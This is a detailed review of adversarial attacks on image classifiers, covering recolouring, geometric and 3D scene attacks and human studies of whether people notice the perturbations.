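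Training on recoloured images works better. Hosseini and Poovendran's retrained VGG16 was 69.1% accurate under their attack, though its accuracy on clean images fell from 93.6% to 89.9%. Laidlaw and Feizi's adversarial training against ReColorAdv raised accuracy under that attack from 3.0% to 45.8%. ReColorAdv uses gradients and can change colours in far more ways than Hosseini and Poovendran's two random shifts, so the lower figure doesn't show that the training was worse.

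### Rotating and shifting the picture

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, gave the attacker three numbers: an angle θ of up to 30° either way, and a horizontal and a vertical shift of up to about 10% of the image size. Measured from the centre, a pixel at (u, v) moves to:

**u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu**
**v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv**

They tried 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, which makes 775 combinations per image. They also tried random choices and a gradient search. Ordinary ResNets kept these accuracies:

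| Search | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random rotation and shift | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| 200 gradient steps | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random choices | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| All 775 combinations | 2.80% | 31.42% |

The gradient search had full access to the network but did about as well as a single random guess. Ten random guesses, which need no such access, did far better.

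A gradient search over rotations and shifts can get stuck at a low peak in the loss, whereas PGD on small pixel changes finds similarly high losses from almost any starting point. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift and found many low peaks. Suppose the loss has a low peak at 5° and a much higher one at −22°. A gradient search that starts at 3° climbs to 5° and stops, because any small turn from there lowers the loss. A grid search that tests angles 2° apart, including −22°, finds the higher peak.

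A gradient search has many more ways around a low peak when it can adjust 3,072 colour values than when it can adjust only three numbers. Grid search takes little computation with three numbers but is impossible with 3,072, since even two settings per value would give 2^3,072 images. A finer grid might find more errors, so 2.80% is an upper bound on the network's true accuracy.

Rotating a picture cuts off its corners and leaves black areas, which might have caused the errors. Engstrom and colleagues therefore added black borders to the images so that nothing was cut off, and retrained the networks on them. The full search still cut accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

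Adding random rotations and shifts to the training images raised worst-case accuracy to 58.90% on CIFAR-10, but by less than 3 points on ImageNet. Training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image raised it to as much as 71.15% on CIFAR-10 and 52.76% on ImageNet. Combining this training with a vote over the network's predictions for several random transformations of each test image raised the figures to 82% and 56%. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, voting raised worst-case accuracy only to 7.85% and cut clean accuracy by 12 points.

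### Bending the picture

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, let every pixel move separately. Their attack, stAdv, gives each pixel in the new image a small displacement (Δu, Δv), and the pixel takes its colour from that point in the original. If the point falls between pixels, the attack blends the four nearest ones. It then solves:

**minimise over f: L_adv + τ · L_flow**

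Here f is the full set of displacements. L_adv is the amount by which another class's raw score exceeds the target's, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack. L_flow adds up the differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels, so it favours smooth bending. (Moving the whole picture in one direction costs nothing.)

Very small movements can change pixel values a lot. At a sharp edge between black and white, moving a pixel by a quarter of its width changes its value by 0.25, about eight times what an 8/255 budget allows. Xiao and colleagues found that the largest displacements were usually near the edges of objects.

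The stAdv attack reached the chosen class in 99.56% of attempts on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 that classified 93.16% of clean images correctly. Gradients work well here even though the change is geometric, which suggests that they work poorly for rotations because there are only three numbers to adjust, compared with 2,048 for stAdv on a 32×32 image.

Averaging each pixel with its neighbours raised accuracy on the bent images to about 45%. But when Xiao and colleagues included the averaging step in the attack, its success rate returned to nearly 100%.

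*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (Aydin, Sen and colleagues, 2021) moves only the colour information and leaves the brightness of every pixel in place, so outlines don't bend. The attack fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 98.1% of images, compared with 97.3% for stAdv. The evaluation left out 1,467 of the 10,000 test images because they had too little colour to move. *STBA* (2024) adapts stAdv to black-box use by estimating gradients.

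### Texture, style and the image's internal code

Bhattad and colleagues' texture attack, tAdv, makes one picture's texture resemble another's. It runs both pictures through a VGG-19 network, multiplies the responses of pairs of filters at each position, and adds up the products across positions. These totals roughly describe texture, because they show which features tend to occur together but not where. The attack changes the first picture's pixels to bring its totals closer to the second's.

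The texture attack worked best when it took texture from the target-class image that the network considered most similar to the original. It reached the target class in about 98% of attempts on a ResNet-50. Texture may not account for all of this success, because the attack can change any pixel and uses the classifier's loss to guide its changes, so it may also add some ordinary adversarial noise. A related attack, AdvCam, disguises the perturbation as a change of style, such as rust on a traffic sign.

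Diffusion models offer a more general way to edit a picture. They generate images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed code (the latent) and then decodes the result into pixels. The latent for a 512×512 image has 16,384 numbers, compared with 786,432 for the image itself.

DiffAttack, by Chen and colleagues, changes this code instead of the pixels:

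1. Compress the picture and run the denoising process backwards for a few steps, which gives a partly noisy code.
2. Denoise the code and decode it into a picture.
3. Measure a surrogate classifier's loss on that picture.
4. Change the noisy code slightly to raise the loss.
5. Go back to step 2.

The denoiser tends to remove fine speckle from each new picture, leaving larger, smoother changes. Chen and colleagues also tried changing the text prompt instead of the code, but the resulting images transferred poorly to other classifiers.

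The attack has two goals besides raising the classifier's loss. Stable Diffusion links words to parts of the picture, and the attack spreads the link for the object's name evenly over all the pixels. If this makes the diffusion model worse at locating the object, it may also fool classifiers the attacker has never seen. The attack also preserves the picture's layout by keeping the similarities between its parts close to those in the original.

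With too few backward steps, the code still determines the picture so closely that the attack can change little, but using too many can remove most of the picture's original content.

*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization and Transferability Enhancement* (2025) describes two other ways to use a diffusion model. AdvDiff steers the generation process towards the target class, and Diff-PGD uses the model to clean the image during the gradient search.

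### When is the new answer correct?

An attack succeeds only if the original label is still right for the altered image. Hosseini and Poovendran write this condition as Ω(x′) = Ω(x), where Ω(x) is what a person sees in the original image x, and x′ is the altered image. Their algorithm doesn't check this condition; they assume that an object's label stays correct when its colour changes but its shape doesn't.

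Changing an object's colour usually doesn't change its correct label on CIFAR-10, because a blue horse is still a horse. ImageNet has many narrower classes, some of which depend on colour. If an attack turns a yellow goldfinch blue, "indigo bunting" becomes a reasonable answer, and an apple turned red no longer fits the label "Granny Smith". In a system that sorts tomatoes by ripeness, colour largely determines the label. A model that changes its answer in these cases is behaving correctly, but the attack is still counted as a success.

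Rules meant to keep colours natural can still let an attack change a feature that identifies the object. ColorFool keeps the colours of skin, sky, plants and water natural, but lets a bird or a piece of fruit take any colour. cAdv has more freedom where the recolouring network's predictions are uncertain, which may well include apples because they come in several colours. The attack could then change the colour that distinguishes one variety from another.

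Geometric changes can also alter the correct label if they are too large. A 6 rotated by 30° is still a 6, but rotated by 180° it is a 9. Enough bending can turn a 1 into a 7. Diffusion-based attacks can also change the object itself, because an edit that actually turned a dog into a cat would be a very effective way to raise the classifier's loss. DiffAttack's layout term discourages such edits but doesn't rule them out.

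Tests of image quality can miss the problem too. Bhattad and colleagues asked people which of two pictures looked realistic, and Yuan and colleagues used an automatic quality score. A convincing picture of a blue bird could do well on both tests and still have the wrong label. A better test would show people only the altered picture and ask them to name the object, using experts where the classes are species.

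Bartoldson and colleagues found that even small pixel changes left about 7% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer matching their original label. Without a similar count for recoloured ImageNet pictures, the published success rates are upper bounds on the classifier's real error rate, because some of the counted errors may be images whose correct label has changed.

The same problem affects training. A developer who recolours training images at random and keeps the old labels teaches the model to ignore colour. That helps a model that recognises trucks, but it would ruin the tomato sorter.

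## What if the object, the light or the camera position is changed in 3D?

An attacker who has a 3D model of a school bus can turn it to any angle, including ones that show the roof or the underside. A renderer, the software that draws a picture of a 3D scene, then computes every pixel. Rotating a photograph of the bus only tilts what is already in view.

### Searching through a scene

The image is R(φ), where φ holds the scene's settings, and the attacker's problem becomes:

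**maximise over φ in the permitted range: L(f(R(φ)), y)**

An object's mesh is a surface made of triangles, and the renderer stores the positions of their corners. To change the object's pose, the attacker applies the same rotation and shift to every corner.

*RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of these attacks, counts 15 works on attacking texture, seven on geometry, five on pose, two on lighting and one on the camera.

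To follow a gradient, the attacker needs the slope of the loss for each scene setting. With I for the rendered image, the chain rule splits it in two:

**∂L/∂φ = ∂L/∂I · ∂I/∂φ**

Backpropagation through the classifier gives the first factor, as in any pixel attack. The second factor is how the pixels change with the scene, which ordinary renderers don't supply, partly because each pixel takes the colour of whichever triangle covers it. As the edge of a yellow bus moves towards a grey pixel, the pixel stays grey until the edge reaches it, then jumps to yellow. The slope of the pixel's colour with respect to the edge's position is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at the jump.

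A differentiable renderer avoids this problem. One popular design replaces the jump with a gradual change, which gives approximate slopes. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) ignores the jumps, which is reasonable as long as the shape changes very little, and derives exact formulas for the shading inside each triangle.

The finite differences method estimates each slope from two renders and needs no special renderer. Each step takes 18 renders for a pose, but 60,000 for a mesh with 10,000 corners.

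Alcorn and colleagues compared these methods on targeted pose attacks. Random search reached the target class in 78% of trials, finite differences in 92%, and the differentiable renderer in 32%. The last figure isn't fairly comparable with the others, because the two renderers drew and lit the objects differently. The choice of targets also favored random search, since they were the 50 wrong answers it had already produced most often for each object. When any wrong answer counted as a success, random search was nearly always enough.

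### Most poses fooled the classifier

Alcorn and colleagues gathered about 100 3D models and kept the best 30, of which 20 were vehicles and the rest were objects such as a traffic light and an umbrella. They first rendered each one from 36 ordinary angles. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier from 2015, got 83.23% of these pictures right, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs.

They then chose all six pose numbers at random. The object could turn to any angle about three axes and sit anywhere in the frame, over a wide range of distances. The background was plain, and they used three levels of light. For the median object, the network classified 3.09% of the pictures correctly, hence the well-known figure that it misclassifies 97% of the pose space.

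That figure includes pictures that a person might not recognise, because the random poses put some objects so far away that they are tiny and others so close that they overflow the frame. The network's correct answers clustered at shorter distances. Its confidence was also usually low when it was wrong, with a median of 0.21, against 0.41 when it was right. Some views don't contain enough information for anyone to identify the object. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) distinguishes "accidental" viewpoints, such as a painting seen edge-on, from views that are merely uncommon.

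The tests of small changes show a more serious weakness. Starting from poses that the network classified correctly, Alcorn and colleagues varied one pose parameter at a time, trying 100 random values for each, and recorded the smallest change that caused an error. This was typically 8.02° for pitch, 9.17° for roll and 10.31° for yaw. Moving the object two pixels sideways could also cause an error. A finer search would probably have found smaller changes, since 100 random angles leave gaps of several degrees.

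Of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence, AlexNet misclassified 99.9% and ResNet-50 99.4%. But AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so its 99.9% is barely evidence that adversarial poses transfer between models. The result for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, is more informative. It correctly identified 81.03% of objects in poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly with high confidence, and 24.50% in poses that had fooled Inception-v3.

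To check the renders against reality, Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 misclassified, and posed their 3D models to match. The network also misclassified 98.3% of the renders that matched photographs of unusual-looking objects, and about 55% of those that matched ordinary-looking photographs. The network does misclassify real objects in odd poses, but the test started from known failures in photographs, so it doesn't measure what share of the rendered failures would also occur with real objects. The team also filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from strange angles, and found misclassified frames of all four.

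The network recognized ball-like objects much more easily than other objects across the whole range of poses. This fits the explanation that photographers rarely show most objects from underneath or upside down, so the network was trained on few such views.

### Changing only the light

Light can reach an object from every direction, in any colour and strength. Liu and colleagues reduced these possibilities to 147 settings for the attacker by describing the light as a mixture of spherical harmonics, which are smooth patterns over a sphere. The simplest pattern is even light from all sides, the next three each make one side brighter than the opposite side, and later ones add finer detail.

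A few smooth patterns are enough because a matt surface collects light from half the sky at once, which blurs any sharp detail in the light. The nine smoothest reproduce the shading of a matt object to within about 1%. Liu and colleagues used 49 patterns for each of the three colours. The colour of a point on the surface is then:

**colour = ρ · Σ U_k g_k(n)**

Here ρ is the surface's own colour, U_k is the strength of pattern k, and g_k(n) is how much pattern k brightens a surface that faces in direction n. The derivative with respect to U_k is ρ · g_k(n), so gradient descent on the light is easy. Leaving out the finer patterns also keeps the attack from using unnatural-looking lighting.

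Liu and colleagues made a ResNet-101 classify a T-shirt as a "miniskirt" by changing only the lighting. When they restricted the light to a model of daylight with three settings, two for the sun's position and one for haze, they still found failures, but with more difficulty.

An adversarial light can fool a network from several sides. Liu and colleagues optimised the lighting for five camera views, and it fooled the network in 64.2% of a larger set of views. Changing the object's shape instead fooled it in 3.6%. They don't explain the gap, but new lighting changes an object's appearance from every side, while a small dent mostly affects views where it is visible.

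The renderer leaves out shadows, shiny surfaces and light that bounces between objects, but training on its images still helped a classifier handle real lighting. Liu and colleagues photographed oranges under 500 lighting patterns from a projector. A network with ordinary training recognised 4.6% of them. Adding 100 renders with random lighting to the training raised this to 40.4%, and adding 100 renders with adversarial lighting instead raised it to 65.8%. This is encouraging, but they tested only oranges.

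### Bending the mesh and painting the turtle

Liu and colleagues attacked the shape by moving the corners of the mesh's triangles. This tilts the triangles, which changes how brightly each one is lit. The classifier had recognised a banana with 99% confidence, but after the attack it labelled the banana a slug with 91% confidence.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, wanted changes that people would hardly see. They gave every object a single flat colour, so that only its shape could identify it, and added the same kind of smoothness penalty as the pixel-bending attack stAdv:

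**Σ ‖Δv_i − Δv_q‖², over all pairs of neighbouring corners i and q**

Here Δv_i is how far and in what direction corner i moves. Most of the movement was at sharp edges near the camera, where a tiny shift tilts the surface strongly and so changes its shading.

With the camera and light fixed, Xiao and colleagues' attack reached its target class in 99.8% of attempts on Inception-v3 and in all attempts on DenseNet. It succeeded less often when the camera moved. After they optimised it over 15 views, it reached the target in 79% of new views within a 15° range, but in only 48% within a 60° range.

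Texture attacks are more robust to camera movement, and the best-known one produced a real object. In 2017, Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation to optimise the colours on a 3D model of a turtle. They then 3D-printed it in colour and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. Inception-v3 labelled the turtle "rifle", the target class, in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16, and was correct in two. For a printed baseball with the target "espresso", the counts were 59, 31 and 10.

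The turtle still has the shape of a turtle, and to a person the pattern looks like slightly odd markings on the shell. The classifier evidently gives such markings more weight than the outline.

### Finding the worst camera position

Alcorn and colleagues needed a ready-made 3D model of each object. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) instead built its models from about 100 photographs of each object, using a neural radiance field (NeRF). A NeRF is a small neural network that learns the colour and density of every point in a scene. To draw a pixel, the renderer follows a line from the camera into the scene and adds up the colours along it, giving more weight to dense points that are not hidden behind others.

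The attacker adjusts six numbers, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position. A person holding a camera can't hit an exact position, so ViewFool looks for a whole cloud of bad views:

**maximise over p: E[ L(f(R(v)), y) ] + λ · H(p)**

Here v is a view drawn from the distribution p, and H(p) is the entropy of p, which grows as the views spread out. Without the entropy term, the search converged on a narrow range of views with a yaw standard deviation of 4.6°, compared with 21.6° at λ = 0.01.

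The NeRF renderer is differentiable, but computing gradients for a full 400×400 picture would have taken over 300 gigabytes of GPU memory. Dong and colleagues instead drew 50 random views at each step, checked which ones raised the loss, and shifted the cloud towards them. Over 100 steps, this takes about 5,000 renders per object. The cloud has a single centre, so one run can miss bad views elsewhere, as *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) points out.

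The team then filmed eight real objects, each from around the view that the search had found, and took 100 frames from each video. ResNet-50 misclassified every frame of a school bus, a keyboard, a shoe and one of two warplanes. (The bus and the planes were presumably scale models, since the objects sat on white paper.) It misclassified 81% to 99% of the frames of the other warplane, a pineapple and a French loaf, but none of the frames of an orange, which looks much the same from every side.

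Dong and colleagues also rendered 10,000 bad views of 100 objects to make a benchmark called ImageNet-V. Most of the 40 classifiers they tried got 70% to 80% of natural views right, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a large vision transformer.

In 2022, Guillaume Leclerc and colleagues published 3DB, a testing tool for developers. The user picks which scene settings to vary, and the tool renders many combinations, runs the model on them and records its outputs. This can reveal a general weakness, such as poor performance on objects seen from above, as well as individual images that the model gets wrong.

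### Unusual views and rare bad views

Studies of 3D changes tend to merge two findings. Models fail on many views simply because those views are unusual, and a search can find rare views that are much worse. A random baseline separates them. Dong and colleagues report one for camera positions. So do Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, who used generative models to turn, move and resize the object in a single photograph. The table gives accuracy:

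| Model | Ordinary views | Random 3D changes | Worst view the search found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (ViewFool) | 80.7% | 46.0% | 2% |
| ViT-B/16 (ViewFool) | 79.3% | 52.5% | 8% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 (AdvDreamer) | 98.0% | 62.6% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o, answering questions (AdvDreamer) | 75.4% | 56.3% | 50.3% |

OpenCLIP matches images to captions, and GPT-4o is a 2024 model from OpenAI that answers in text. The first three models lost more to the search than to the random changes. GPT-4o lost 19 percentage points to random changes and only another six to the search. However, the search was a transfer attack on GPT-4o, so a direct attack might have done more damage.

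Some of the damage in the AdvDreamer rows may come from the image processing rather than the 3D change. The baseline is the untouched photograph, while every altered picture went through a 3D reconstruction and a diffusion model. On a five-point scale, the altered pictures scored 2.52 for realism and 2.57 for physical plausibility, even after Ruan and colleagues added a term that favours natural-looking results. A better baseline would have been a picture that went through the same steps with the object left in its original pose.

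Ordinary changes of view still reduce the performance of much newer models. Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, and output a robot's movements. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites a benchmark on which their success rate fell from over 90% to below 30% when testers changed the camera's viewpoint. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) moved a simulated camera around the robot in 5° steps, up to 90° either way. At unseen positions, a standard model called π₀ slid a block to its target in 18.3% of attempts and switched off a lamp in 29.8%. A method designed to handle new camera positions raised these rates to 44.5% and 58.0%. No one searched for bad views in these tests, so the results don't measure the worst case.

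### Scenes made of Gaussian splats

Since 2023, many developers have replaced NeRFs with 3D Gaussian splatting, which builds a scene from a large number of soft, coloured ellipsoids. *DefenseSplat* (2026) describes the renderer as differentiable and fast enough for real-time use. These properties make gradient attacks on whole scenes more practical, but *DefenseSplat* notes that few researchers have explored them.

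Each ellipsoid's colour can vary with the viewing direction, which lets a scene show reflections. Spherical harmonics, the same smooth patterns that Liu and colleagues used for light, describe this variation. Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, used it to hide an adversarial texture on a car that looks normal except from chosen directions. In a second attack, they ran PGD directly on the ellipsoids to fool an object detector.

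*ComplicitSplat* (2025) extends the hidden-texture idea to a black-box attack, in which the attacker alters a publicly available scene without access to the detector. The attack worked on several detectors, including four versions of YOLO.

These attacks change a scene file rather than a physical object. An attacker would struggle to reproduce them on a street, because ordinary paint doesn't show a different picture when someone walks round the car. The more plausible victim is a developer who downloads a scene to train or test a robot or a car.

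### From a render to the real object

A rendered attack shows that a model gives a wrong answer to one computer-generated image. The model may not make the same mistake on the real object, especially if the render doesn't match it closely. Even when Alcorn and colleagues recreated 56 photographs by hand as renders, with the same objects, poses and backgrounds, the classifier's top answer agreed for only 71.43% of the pairs.

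Three of the attacks above also faced a more realistic test:

| Attack | Success in the first setting | More realistic test | Success there |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeshAdv on Inception-v3 | 99.8% | Photorealistic renderer, same camera and light | 60.9% |
| ViewFool on ResNet-50 | 98% | Original 3D model instead of its NeRF copy | 91% |
| AdvDreamer on OpenCLIP | 100% | Video of 12 real objects in similar poses | 48.7% |

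MeshAdv's drop is larger than it looks, because 99.8% counts only the chosen wrong class, while 60.9% counts any wrong answer. The chosen class barely transferred. The attack relies on slight changes in shading, which another renderer draws differently, so a manufactured copy could well do worse. Turning an object around is a much coarser change and should transfer better, as it did for ViewFool. AdvDreamer's views lost about half their effect on real objects, which suggests that flaws in the generated pictures caused some of the errors.

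The effect of the background is also unsettled. Alcorn and colleagues used plain grey for their main tests and ImageNet-V uses white. A plain background isolates the object, but it also removes the road that might help a classifier recognise a bus. Surroundings also matter when attackers use wrapped vehicles, shadows or projected light to carry out attacks of this kind on real streets.

The tests on real objects are also small, and most lack the random baseline that made the simulated results easy to interpret. Dong and colleagues' search found a view from which ResNet-50 misclassified a shoe in all 100 frames, but they don't report how often it would have misclassified the same shoe from a random view.

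## Do people notice the changes?

"Noticing" can mean several things, and most studies test only one of them. People may spot a difference when they see the original alongside the changed picture, or they may see that the picture looks altered even without the original. Whether they name the object correctly is a separate question. People can see that a blue horse looks altered and still call it a horse, but they misread a 3 neatly redrawn as an 8 without suspecting any change.

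### With the original alongside

Patches don't have to be visible, although *Local Gradients Smoothing* and most other work on patches assume they are. *IAP* (2025) describes a method for making digital patches that limits how visible the changes are and places them where people are less likely to see them. In its user study, 28 people with a machine-learning background compared clean pictures with patched versions and said whether the left one, the right one, both or neither had been altered. They picked out the altered picture 94.5% of the time for an earlier patch method, but only 4.2% for *IAP*.

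This is strong evidence because people could compare with the clean picture and most knew about adversarial examples. But the patches were digital, and changes this faint might be lost in printing.

### Without the original

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested small-norm perturbations designed to transfer to vision-language models. People saw 25 perturbed and 25 clean pictures in random order and labelled each one as perturbed or clean. They flagged 42% of the perturbed pictures at a budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. At the smaller budget they also mistook more clean pictures for perturbed ones, so some of the 27.4% they caught were probably guesses.

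A second test compared four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. People flagged 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. All 40 pictures were perturbed, but the researchers told people that exactly half were and asked them to pick 20. The average therefore had to be 50%, so these percentages aren't detection rates, but they do show that attacks with the same budget can differ a lot in visibility.

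### Six colour and diffusion attacks

Colour and diffusion attacks have no norm budget, so only tests with people can show whether their changes go unnoticed. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough such test in *SCOOTER*. They attacked a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at 4/255, using 2,966 ImageNet photographs that had no obvious edits.

The 346 participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and show that they understood the task. Each then rated 50 real and 50 altered pictures, one at a time, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Each person saw a random selection of pictures, so they usually did not see both versions of the same photograph.

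Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to check whether altered pictures look as real as unaltered photographs. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because a small study may miss a difference. An attack passes only if the data show that the average ratings of real and altered pictures differ by less than 0.2. The researchers chose this margin because the average rating for real photographs varied by nearly that much across groups of 50 participants drawn repeatedly from their data.

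| Attack | Success on the model | Rating of altered pictures | Rating of real pictures | Altered pictures flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 88.7% |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61.4% |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29.5% |

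All six attacks failed the test by a wide margin. Even for AdvPP, the gap between real and altered pictures was 1.11 points, more than five times the permitted difference.

In Fazlija and colleagues' table, the attacks that fooled the model more often generally produced pictures that looked more altered. Ranking the six attacks by success and by realism rating gives a correlation of −0.83. This suggests that the two are related, although the paper concludes that they are not correlated. Six attacks are too few to establish a rule, but a seventh, a transfer attack, fits the pattern. It fooled the model on only 3.6% of the photographs and got a rating of −0.52.

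More complex methods did not always produce better-looking pictures. The simple hue and saturation shift from 2018 got a better rating than four of the other five attacks. Its lead over ACA is doubtful, because people who saw ACA's pictures also became less sure about the real ones. The gap between real and altered pictures was slightly smaller for ACA (1.87 points) than for the hue shift (1.98). People rated only successful attacks, so each method's score comes from a different set of photographs, and the hue shift may have succeeded mainly on those that needed little change.

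**Can a model do the screening?** Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same instructions and scale. It rated 95.8% of the real photographs as real and flagged most pictures from the first four attacks in the table, but it gave AdvPP's pictures an average of +0.50. GPT-4o can help a researcher reject a conspicuous attack for about $5, compared with $293 for a human study, but a good score from it does not show that people would be fooled.

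Automatic quality measures did worse. A combination of eight ranked Natural Color Fool first, although people rated it worst. Fazlija and colleagues also compared 15 measures with people's ratings of individual pictures. TOPIQ, the best overall, had a correlation of 0.46 for the hue shift, but below 0.3 for every other attack and about zero for cAdv.

**Limits of the study.** The target model already resisted small changes, so the attacks may have needed larger ones than they would against an ordinary model. Participants had been taught what edits look like and were looking for them, so someone scrolling past a photograph would probably notice less. The participants used their own screens, had a median age of 29 and came disproportionately from South Africa.

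People may have recognized some adversarial images by their size. DiffAttack worked at 224×224 pixels and AdvPP at 256×256, while most of the real photographs kept their original dimensions. The study also did not ask people to name the objects, which matters most for ACA because Fazlija and colleagues describe its results as new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

### Equal norms can look very different

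Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked people to name what they saw. They divided 399 participants into groups so that nobody saw two versions of the same picture. One group saw unaltered pictures, another saw pictures altered in ways meant to fool only the network, and a third saw pictures with changes of about the same norm that were meant to fool people as well.

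| Norm and size of change | Pictures | Correct, unaltered | Correct, attack on the network only | Correct, attack on people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 5% of pixels | Handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The saliency-map attack changed about 38 of the 784 pixels in each digit image, and people could still read the digit. A member of the research team then used photo-editing software to change about 35 pixels per digit, and people almost always misread the result. The L0 norm counts changed pixels but ignores where they are. Scattered pixels look like specks, but the same number in a line can add a stroke that turns one digit into another.

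For the CIFAR-10 pictures, Sharif and colleagues adjusted the perturbations to raise or lower structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. Their L∞ budget of 0.1 was about three times the usual 8/255, and their L2 budget of 6 was twelve times the usual 0.5. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people often misname pictures at the usual budgets, although Bartoldson and colleagues found some CIFAR-10 pictures that no longer matched their label at 8/255.

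A change can also have a large norm when the picture looks much the same, as with a slight rotation. In two CIFAR-10 examples from Sharif and colleagues, a rotation or shift changed at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values and had an L2 norm of at least 15.83. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives a similar example with handwritten digits, in which a digit of another class is closer to the original than a noisy copy of the same digit is, whether measured by the L0, L1 or L2 norm.

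SSIM, which scores the structural similarity of two images, doesn't reliably match what people notice. One of the rotated pictures scored only 0.36 out of 1. When Sharif and colleagues replaced an actor's face in a photograph with another actor's, the result scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for a noisy copy of the original photograph.

### Measuring colour as people see it

A change of 10 units in a red value can be obvious in one colour and hard to see in another. CIELAB is a perceptual colour space like the CIELUV space used in ReColorAdv, and the CIEDE2000 formula corrects some of its remaining errors. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives these rough thresholds for CIEDE2000:

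| Difference between two colours | What people see |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | No difference |
| 1 to 2 | A difference on close inspection |
| 2 to 10 | A difference at a glance |
| Above 10 | Different colours |

An attacker can use this formula to put larger changes where people are less likely to see them. Zhao, Liu and Larson did this in 2020 by replacing the L2 term in Carlini and Wagner's attack with the CIEDE2000 difference. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), this allowed perturbations with larger norms to stay hard to see and transfer better to other models.

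*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (2022) compared a related attack, PerC-AL, with Carlini and Wagner's original attack on ImageNet. Both succeeded about 99% of the time. The colour difference, accumulated over the whole image, was 90.62 for PerC-AL and 152.51 for the original. PerC-AL was built to minimise this score, so the lower figure shows that the optimisation works but not how much less people notice the changes.

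CIEDE2000 is also awkward to optimise because its corrections make the formula complicated, so *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) uses plain CIELAB distance. LPIPS instead compares two pictures by a neural network's internal features. It was among the 15 measures in Fazlija and colleagues' comparison, none of which reliably matched people's ratings across all six attacks.

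### Can a perturbation sway a person?

Small perturbations can also influence what people think they see, although much less than they influence models.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed perturbations on ten networks at once. They added a layer to each network to blur the picture away from the centre, as the eye does. They showed 38 people the perturbed pictures, each for about 63 milliseconds, and asked, for example, whether the picture showed a cat or a dog. The budget was 32/255, large enough for people to see the perturbation.

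A perturbation might cause mistakes only because it makes the picture less clear. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size but removed nearly all its effect on networks. Most people did worse with the upright version: 22 of 35 with cats and dogs, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with broccoli and cabbage.

People also saw pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" when the choices were "cat" and "dog". They chose the target class more often than chance, a preference that blur alone would not produce.

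Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report the size of the effect for what appear to be the same 38 people. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down control, and Cohen's d was 0.66. (Cohen's d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation.)

Elsayed and colleagues write that their perturbations generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. But Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test without a time limit on 50 new people and found an error rate of 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the control. A perturbation this large may simply have hidden useful details.

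They therefore ran three more experiments with budgets of 2/255 to 16/255 and nearly 400 people in each. In one of them, people saw two versions of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette, and chose the version that looked more like a cat. One version was perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In other rounds people chose the version that looked more like a truck, so preferring the clearer picture would not produce the effect. Both pictures stayed on the screen until the person answered.

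People's choices matched the perturbation's intended effect about 55% to 57% of the time, averaged over all four perturbation budgets, compared with 50% for guessing. At a budget of 2/255, they matched 52% of the time (Cohen's d = 0.18). The choices of a network that wasn't used to compute the perturbations matched 85.3% of the time.

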